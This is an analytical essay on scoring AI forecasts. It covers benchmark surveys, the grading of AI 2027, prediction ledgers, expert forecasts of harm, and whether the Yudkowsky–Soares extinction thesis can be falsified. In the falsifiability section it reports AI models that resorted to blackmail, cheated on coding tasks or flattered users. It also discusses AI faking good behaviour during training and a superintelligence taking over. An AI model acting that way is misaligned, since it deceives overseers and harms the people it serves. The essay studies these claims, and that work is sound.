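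### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey that avoids the problem of early scoring by asking for forecasts for the end of 2025. Its 421 participants were mostly followers of the website AI Digest.

| Value at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
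| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were close on most benchmarks and overestimated one. Their accuracy was partly luck. On FrontierMath, people who answered before OpenAI announced a much stronger model were around 30% too low, those who answered afterwards were around 10% too high, and the overall median happened to fall between the two.

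About 110 to 150 people also gave 80% intervals for each question. The share of intervals containing the result ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-Bench Verified, with an average of about 77%. This suggests good calibration, but the evidence is limited because all the intervals concern the same seven outcomes.

Three quarters of the respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. So a group made up mostly of people seriously worried about AI forecast its near-term abilities well. This is evidence against the view that such people are carried away by hype. It does not show that their fears are justified, since optimists with the same interest in benchmarks might have done just as well.

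In the survey, people who expected this kind of AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance (p = .39). Epoch AI suggests one reason why benchmark scores can't settle the argument about timelines. Some people have long timelines because they expect scores to rise slowly. Others, such as the researcher Ege Erdil, expect scores to rise fast but think they are a poor guide to when AI can do real jobs. A year of high scores would be evidence against only the first view.

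Four questions dealt more directly with danger, by covering whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that question was never resolved. Even the weapons rating measures a capability, because a model can meet the standard by being able to help an amateur, whether or not anyone uses it to hurt people.

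### Who was too slow

Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, made the broadest comparison of forecaster groups so far in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Looking back over 18 months, he found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever they predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months.

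The largest misses were in mathematics. The median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something close to what happened, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

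Todd's own panel forecasts were also mostly higher than other people's but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, but the actual score had reached 40% by the end of 2025. However, Todd's median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 looks too high. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

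Todd's ranking is useful but informal. The groups answered different questions at different times, and Todd was one of the forecasters compared. Most of the errors also share one cause. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure this would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so nearly every forecast based on the old one was wrong. Company leaders may have understood AI better than the superforecasters, or they may always be optimistic and happened to be speaking when progress was fast.

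The allowance for company leaders is also generous. If someone says an event is 90% likely within six months and it happens after 18, their Brier score is 0.81. The leaders' forecasts were wrong, though multiplying their dates by up to three may be a sensible way to use them. No group's views about catastrophe counted for or against it in Todd's comparison.

### A scenario written for checking

Most warnings about AI can't be checked for years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *AI 2027*. They complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and wrote a detailed story of AI progress from mid-2025, with two endings. The story includes numbers for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, so readers can check much of it long before they can check the endings.

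Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates a "pace of progress" for each number, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion that June, but OpenAI got there in October, which by a simple calculation is a pace of about one third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

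Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The 65% grade isn't a proper score, because the scenario gives no probabilities. An author who was 90% sure of this path would get the same grade as one who thought it only slightly more likely than the alternatives. A proper scoring rule would penalize the first author much more for being wrong.

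A forecaster's most likely year for an event can also differ from their median year. Suppose someone gives an AI milestone a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later or never. Their most likely year is 2027, but they think there is a 75% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year, and their median is 2029. If they write a story in which it arrives in 2027, they should expect reality to be slower than the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. A pace below 1 is therefore roughly what they should have expected. Other forecasters could use the same distinction to excuse a scenario that ran too fast, unless they publish their medians alongside it.

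Lifland and Kokotajlo also had to choose how to combine the numbers after seeing them. Averaging over categories of prediction put progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions, which they thought less informative, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on coding time horizons was 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had originally published, which contained an error, and 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model behind the scenario.

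The AI Futures Project, which publishes these updates, lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025 after a METR study suggested a lower figure. In a later comment, it said its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had previously believed for early 2025. Progress on this measure looks slow compared with the scenario largely because AI had been less helpful than the group thought when it wrote the scenario.

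The AI 2027 authors graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but unlike him they used the less flattering average as their headline figure and published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so others can redo the calculation. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, rated the scenario more favorably than they did, estimating that reality was only about a month behind it.

The pace measure has advantages over a list of hits and misses. It gives credit for near misses, shows whether the scenario was too fast or too slow, and produces a result within months. Readers can also use it to adjust the scenario's later dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, for instance, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

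Kokotajlo and Lifland now also publish probabilities. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. An interval score would penalize Lifland about 43 points for the width of his interval and Kokotajlo about three, before any penalty for missing the actual date. Both forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible, so nobody will be able to score either one if governments slow development.

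One of these probabilities has already done badly. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance. This failure is more informative than the 65% because they had stated beforehand how surprised they would be. The result is uncertain, though, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up at Anthropic as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

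All of these grades are for forecasts of capability, business and the speed of research. In one of the scenario's endings, AI kills almost everyone. A correct forecast of OpenAI's revenue is evidence for that ending only because it suggests that very capable AI may arrive soon.

### Ledgers of hits and misses

Several websites now keep public records of AI predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects those it calls the "loudest". By September 2026 it had listed 11 predictions. Five had a final verdict, and only one was a hit.

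This result seems to contradict Todd, who found that almost everyone had underestimated AI, but the difference comes from who gets onto the list. In three of the four misses, Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. People who expected little progress rarely make news, so their errors don't appear. One hit in five shows that the boldest claims often fail, but not that forecasters in general expected too much.

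The fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The ledger grades this on whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists had grown by then, so Hinton's advice was bad. But employment figures do not show whether AI was better at reading scans, which was the other part of his remark.

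The one hit in the ledger was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano about AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at only at least 16%, and Christiano at 8%. A forecast of 16% gets a Brier score of 0.71, which is better than Christiano's 0.85 but much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Listing the bet as a hit suggests that Yudkowsky predicted the event, when he had only given it a higher probability than Christiano did.

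Hit-or-miss grading rewards people who say nothing definite. Suppose a researcher names ten dramatic events, gives each a 30% chance, and three of them happen. The researcher is perfectly calibrated, but a grader who ignores the probabilities would count seven misses. A colleague who says only that AI "could be very disruptive" has no misses, because the claim is too vague to grade. Researchers who want to protect their reputations therefore have a reason to be vague. Sempere and Lawsen found a weaker version of this problem on forecasting sites, where people can improve their average by skipping hard questions.

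Some records reduce the problem of people picking out only the most striking predictions afterwards. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the industry, publishes its own predictions for the next 12 months and grades all of them. The wording still leaves room for argument. One prediction, that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard", was counted as correct because a Chinese model led one ranking for web development. The report graded another, that opposition to data centres would sway some of the November 2026 elections, as "partial" because it came out before the results.

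*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The "on track" ratings are still forecasts by the grader. The scorecard states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

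The AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks named people across many claims, including 22 each from Aschenbrenner and the researcher Carl Shulman. This is better than judging someone on one famous remark. But comparing people who make bold predictions with those who would rather not make any requires a panel in which everyone gives probabilities for the same questions.

### Forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked LEAP's experts directly about harm in the ninth LEAP survey, in May and June 2026. According to the institute, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The tenth survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers benefits.

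These two numbers help show how much a forecaster's record on capabilities should matter. Suppose someone accepts both, ignores the scenarios in between, and used to give rapid progress a 20% chance. Their overall risk estimate was 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If recent results persuade them that rapid progress is 60% likely, their estimate rises to 6.8%. It has not quite doubled, even though the probability of rapid progress has tripled. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median forecast for a catastrophe of this size was more than five times the superforecasters'. Most of a gap that large must come from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, which no benchmark tests.

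Data will soon be available for some of the harm questions, but not all of it will be easy to use. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the 2026 total long before 2030, when people can decide how fast AI progressed. Until then, an organiser can't tell which of the two forecasts to score.

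Clear criteria can also exclude an event similar to the one people had in mind. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute was right to apply the rule as written, although many people would say the forecasters who expected early restrictions had understood the situation better.

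The best early test may be the question about a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that the disaster, if it happens, will come by 2031. That implies a probability by 2031 of about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so the two groups will get almost the same score as each other whether or not it happens by then.

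## Theories that predict the outcome but not the path

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI much smarter than people, built with anything like today's methods, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident of that outcome, but they don't claim to know when such an AI will arrive or most of what will happen first. If that is the right way to think about AI, the benchmark scores and revenue figures that other forecasters predict are weak evidence for or against their view.

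### Easy calls and hard calls

The book separates "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls". Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can work out where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but the ice will melt, because almost every path the molecules could take ends that way.

Yudkowsky had given a more everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you are sure you will arrive, because your friend knows the way and wants you to catch your flight. Similarly, you can expect Garry Kasparov to beat a weaker grandmaster without being able to predict any of his moves. Yudkowsky points out that this belief has content, because a draw or a loss would count against it. By the same reasoning, if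 a superintelligent AI were playing against humanity, you could expect it to win without being able to predict how.

The date is hard to predict. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, points out that when Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have added that the first test was six years away. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Only the available computing power follows a steady trend, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to spoil the forecast. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law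 were true, people would know only that the danger was growing, because nobody knows today's minimum.

Yudkowsky has also given more personal reasons for not naming years. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes him as saying that naming them harms people's thinking, that he fears "my verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions", and that timelines can be bad for mental health. He conceded that his behaviour seems to imply a median well before 2050. The essay replies that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that repeatedly telling readers they are doomed doesn't protect their mental health either. Both replies seem fair. The argument from ignorance is better, but it supports spreading probability over many years, and a forecaster can still write those probabilities down.

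The comparisons with ice and chess also rely on experience that nobody has with superintelligence. People are sure that ice will melt and that Kasparov will win because they have seen many similar cases. The airport example requires knowing what the driver wants, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict. Their argument therefore depends more on the ice comparison than on the airport one. It requires that almost all the goals training might produce lead to human extinction, just as almost all the paths the molecules might take lead to melted ice.

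### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that no observation could count against this view until it is too late. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and their critics say its work will destroy the world, so they are not neutral. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about AI trained by methods like today's, so their theory should predict something about today's AI.
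2. If it makes testable predictions only about future superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".
3. The misbehaviour they cite does not support it. Their examples include AI models that resorted to blackmail, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users, and one that called itself "MechaHitler". These are human faults, not alien ones, and they are rare.
4. They dismiss good behaviour as weak evidence because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. By that reasoning, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be planning to poison everyone.
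5. They did not foresee language models, or that such capable AI would be easy to make friendly. After each surprise they have said that their theory allowed for it.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the theory only ever explains events afterwards, which makes it closer to theology than to science.

The cookie example is less damaging than it looks. A poisoner and a generous colleague would both hand out cookies, so the cookies are no evidence either way. People eat them because they know from long experience that poisoners are extremely rare. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent AI, and the two sides disagree about how common bad goals would be.

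S.K., who answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, adds that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so one with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly argues that some dangerous behaviour may need abilities that current models lack. The commenter adds that if a person can think of a way for an AI to fake good behaviour during training, a smarter AI might too.

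A claim may be true even if it can't be tested until late. You can't say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Physicists can be this confident only because they have watched other atoms of the same kind. People who can predict an ending can usually also predict something about the middle. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes should find it next month. A theory of AI that makes no such intermediate predictions may be right, but its supporters need another good reason to be so sure.

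### What near-term results can separate

A likelihood ratio, like the one used earlier to compare forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, makes it clearer what each side can claim. Multiplying the odds between two theories by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist about AI risk both give a 70% chance that AI will do most programming by 2030. Whether or not it does, both will have given the result the same probability, so it won't change the odds between their theories. If two theories give the same probabilities to every combination of near-term events, no near-term indicator can help show which is right. That could be one reason the indicators researchers have tried so far have removed so little uncertainty.

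Pessimists can still become more confident as AI improves, because some of their rivals expected something different. The table uses invented numbers to show how a reader who starts with three views responds to rapid progress.

| View | Reader's probability before | Chance it gave to rapid progress | Reader's probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays limited for decades | 60% | 10% | 23% |
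| Powerful AI, ending in catastrophe | 20% | 50% | 38% |
| Powerful AI, ending well | 20% | 50% | 38% |

The reader's probability of catastrophe rightly almost doubles, but the probability of a good ending rises by the same amount. Pessimists can claim credit for predicting the progress when compared with people who thought AI would stay limited, but not when compared with optimists who also expected it.

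Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes claim that current evidence favours their theory over the optimists'. They write that incidents of misbehaviour are just what their theory predicts, and not what the theory that AI is easy to make nice predicts. Suppose their theory gave such incidents a 60% chance and the rival theory gave them 30%. The incidents would then double the odds in their favour, while an absence of incidents would have multiplied the odds by 40/70, or about 0.57. If the theories had instead given 6% and 3%, the incidents would still double the odds, but their absence would barely change them, multiplying them by about 0.97. Anyone who counts bad behaviour as support for their theory must therefore count good behaviour against it, at least slightly, and should say beforehand how much.

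Barnett and colleagues have a similar difficulty. They say the theory makes no testable predictions about current AI, but also that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill people, which users rarely if ever see. These claims can't both be true of the same theory. Their complaint makes more sense as a criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares, who they think keep revising what the theory implies.

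### One theory or a pair?

Barnett had made much the same complaint about MIRI in an earlier online discussion. Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, replied that a theory is falsifiable only relative to a rival. He argued that calling theory X unfalsifiable means that X and its rival Y make the same predictions, so Y is just as unfalsifiable. He thought critics should instead say that they find X less plausible to begin with and don't expect to see anything soon that would change their minds.

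Another participant objected that some theories are one-sided. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute "Jesus will not return", but no amount of waiting can refute "Jesus will return". Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is slight evidence against "Jesus will return".

Kokotajlo's answer works only if the theory includes some sort of schedule. If the theory gives the event a 5% chance each year and its rival gives it none, 20 years without the event multiply the odds favoring the theory over its rival by about 0.36. If the theory predicts only that the event will happen eventually, the wait is no evidence against it. For AI, the wait that matters starts when somebody builds a superintelligence. If people are still alive many years later, it will be clear that Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong, but if everyone dies, nobody will be left to see that the optimists were. "Everyone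 dies" is therefore falsifiable in the ordinary sense, but the test comes too late to help anyone decide whether to build the AI.

Kokotajlo still thinks the word "unfalsifiable" is useful for judging people. In his view, good forecasters look for predictions that differ from everyone else's and offer bets, while fortune-tellers and pundits avoid such predictions. By that standard he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some other people who worry about AI. Barnett said he would not normally call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made detailed predictions for the next several years. Kokotajlo's view of the danger is similar to MIRI's but less extreme, so people who hold such a view can still make near-term forecasts.

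### How much confidence is left

Someone who gives catastrophe a 95% chance without knowing the path must think that almost every likely path leads there. Suppose a group of paths has a total probability of w, and the chance of catastrophe on them is c. The overall chance can't be more than

1 − w(1 − c)

For the overall chance of catastrophe to reach 95%, w(1 − c) must be 5% or less. If there is a 20% chance (w) that AI becomes powerful gradually, with developers fixing faults as they appear, the chance of catastrophe on that path (c) must be at least 75%. Barnett and colleagues expect something like this gradual path, so a pessimist who is 95% sure of catastrophe can't simply say that nobody knows how it would turn out.

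Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about that path is that any fix tested on a weak AI must work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone. Lawfare's review calls their thesis unproven, partly because it is still unclear what will happen before the first superhuman AI. A reader who agrees with the review should assign a lower probability to extinction than Yudkowsky and Soares do, even if the rest of their argument is sound.

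Their refusal to bet on one story is easier to defend. *Resources for Part II*, also on the book's website, explains that every choice in a scenario can be plausible while the scenario as a whole is very unlikely. If ten choices each have a 70% chance of being right, the whole story has less than a 3% chance of coming true.

A forecaster who is silent about the path on principle still makes a definite claim about the outcome, and takes no credit for anything that happens before it. The vague forecaster in *Beware boasting*, by contrast, is a financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is brewing in the markets, then takes credit whenever share prices fall. One way to make the silence checkable is to adopt someone else's numbers, for example by saying, "Until superintelligence arrives, I expect whatever Metaculus expects." If the forecaster later claims to have seen some event coming,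 readers can point out that Metaculus gave it the same probability.

Yudkowsky has not always stayed silent about the path. According to the essay, he mocked Metaculus forecasters for changing their estimates slowly and predictably, but published no forecasts of his own to compare with theirs. He also claimed that events had supported his views more than those of Robin Hanson, his opponent in an old debate about AI. A principled refusal to predict the path doesn't excuse a vague prediction of the outcome, such as one that depends on the undefined "it" in the book's title.

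### What a pessimist could put on record

The formula above suggests that forecasters could commit to publishing the chance of catastrophe on each of several paths, along with the probability of each path. A pessimist might say 97% if AI improves suddenly, 90% if it improves gradually, and 30% if researchers first learn to read an AI's goals reliably. Most of these forecasts will never resolve, but readers can check that they combine to give the overall estimate. They will also know how far the pessimist's estimate should fall if researchers do learn to read those goals.

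Pessimists could also list observations that would lower their confidence. The prediction market *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* describes one, and traders bet on whether Yudkowsky would then admit error. AI systems must earn a larger share of world output than human workers do, and some people must still be alive within 24 months of that point. Traders put the chance of an admission at 46%. But the market measures what they expect Yudkowsky to say, and he could reply that these AI systems were not yet superintelligent. His own number, given in advance, would be more useful.

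An earlier test would have to concern the main disagreement about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced people who like ice cream, something nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could adjust only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so developers mostly get what they train for. Researchers could train new models towards a stated goal, ask both sides to predict how the models will behave in unfamiliar situations where they have more power than before, and then check the predictions. If the optimists gave an 80% chance to the models keeping the intended goal and the pessimists gave 20%, one clear result would shift the odds between the two views by a factor of four. Pessimists could object that weak models show little about strong ones, but they would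 have to say so before the experiment. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* recommends looking for accessible tests like this, on which two theories make different predictions.

Yudkowsky did make a nearer-term prediction in that essay. He mostly suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up and trained with 2021 techniques, would not get much beyond what he expected of GPT-4. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers also changed their methods, so he can say the prediction was never tested. Even if it was wrong, that would not show that AI is safe, because the prediction was about what AI could do.

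### Bets on the end of the world

People have made the kind of extinction bet described earlier, in which the optimist pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn later accepted the same terms, with $250 paid up front and $500 to be repaid.

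Yudkowsky's side of the bet looks like a claim that the world has at least an even chance of ending by 2030, although Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says he did not mean those odds entirely seriously. The bet is even weaker evidence of his beliefs because it works like a loan. Repaying double the $100 after 13 years amounts to borrowing at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and an ordinary loan would also go unpaid if everybody died. If a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at that rate, he would be no better off with the bet, whatever he thought of the danger. Caplan's other savings would also be worthless after the end of the world, so for money he meant to save until 2030, he only had to decide whether 5.5% above inflation was a good return. The terms show what the two men believe only if they can't borrow or save at similar rates elsewhere.

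Pessimists can't gain reputation from these bets either. Caplan adds another win to his public betting record if the world survives, but nobody will be left to credit Yudkowsky if it doesn't. Pessimists can therefore only lose these bets in public, even if their probabilities were correct.

People can bet instead on a dramatic event that the winners would survive. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The bet is good for them if they think the chance is above 20%, though that threshold is somewhat higher if money will matter less to them in a much richer world. The criterion is precise, and the stakes are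 large enough that losing would hurt. But pessimists and optimists about AI risk could both expect growth like that, so the result will mainly test the view that AI will be an ordinary technology.

The same is true of a $5,000 bet between Caplan and Karnofsky that runs until the end of 2044. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. He can win either way, and Caplan is the judge.

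Pessimists could also bet that governments will restrict AI, since they are more likely to be alive to collect if governments do. But the odds they accept would mostly reflect what they expect politicians to do. A bet on the training experiment would address the disagreement more directly. If one side gives the models an 80% chance of keeping the intended goal and the other gives 20%, both should be willing to bet at even odds, and the winner could collect within a year or so.
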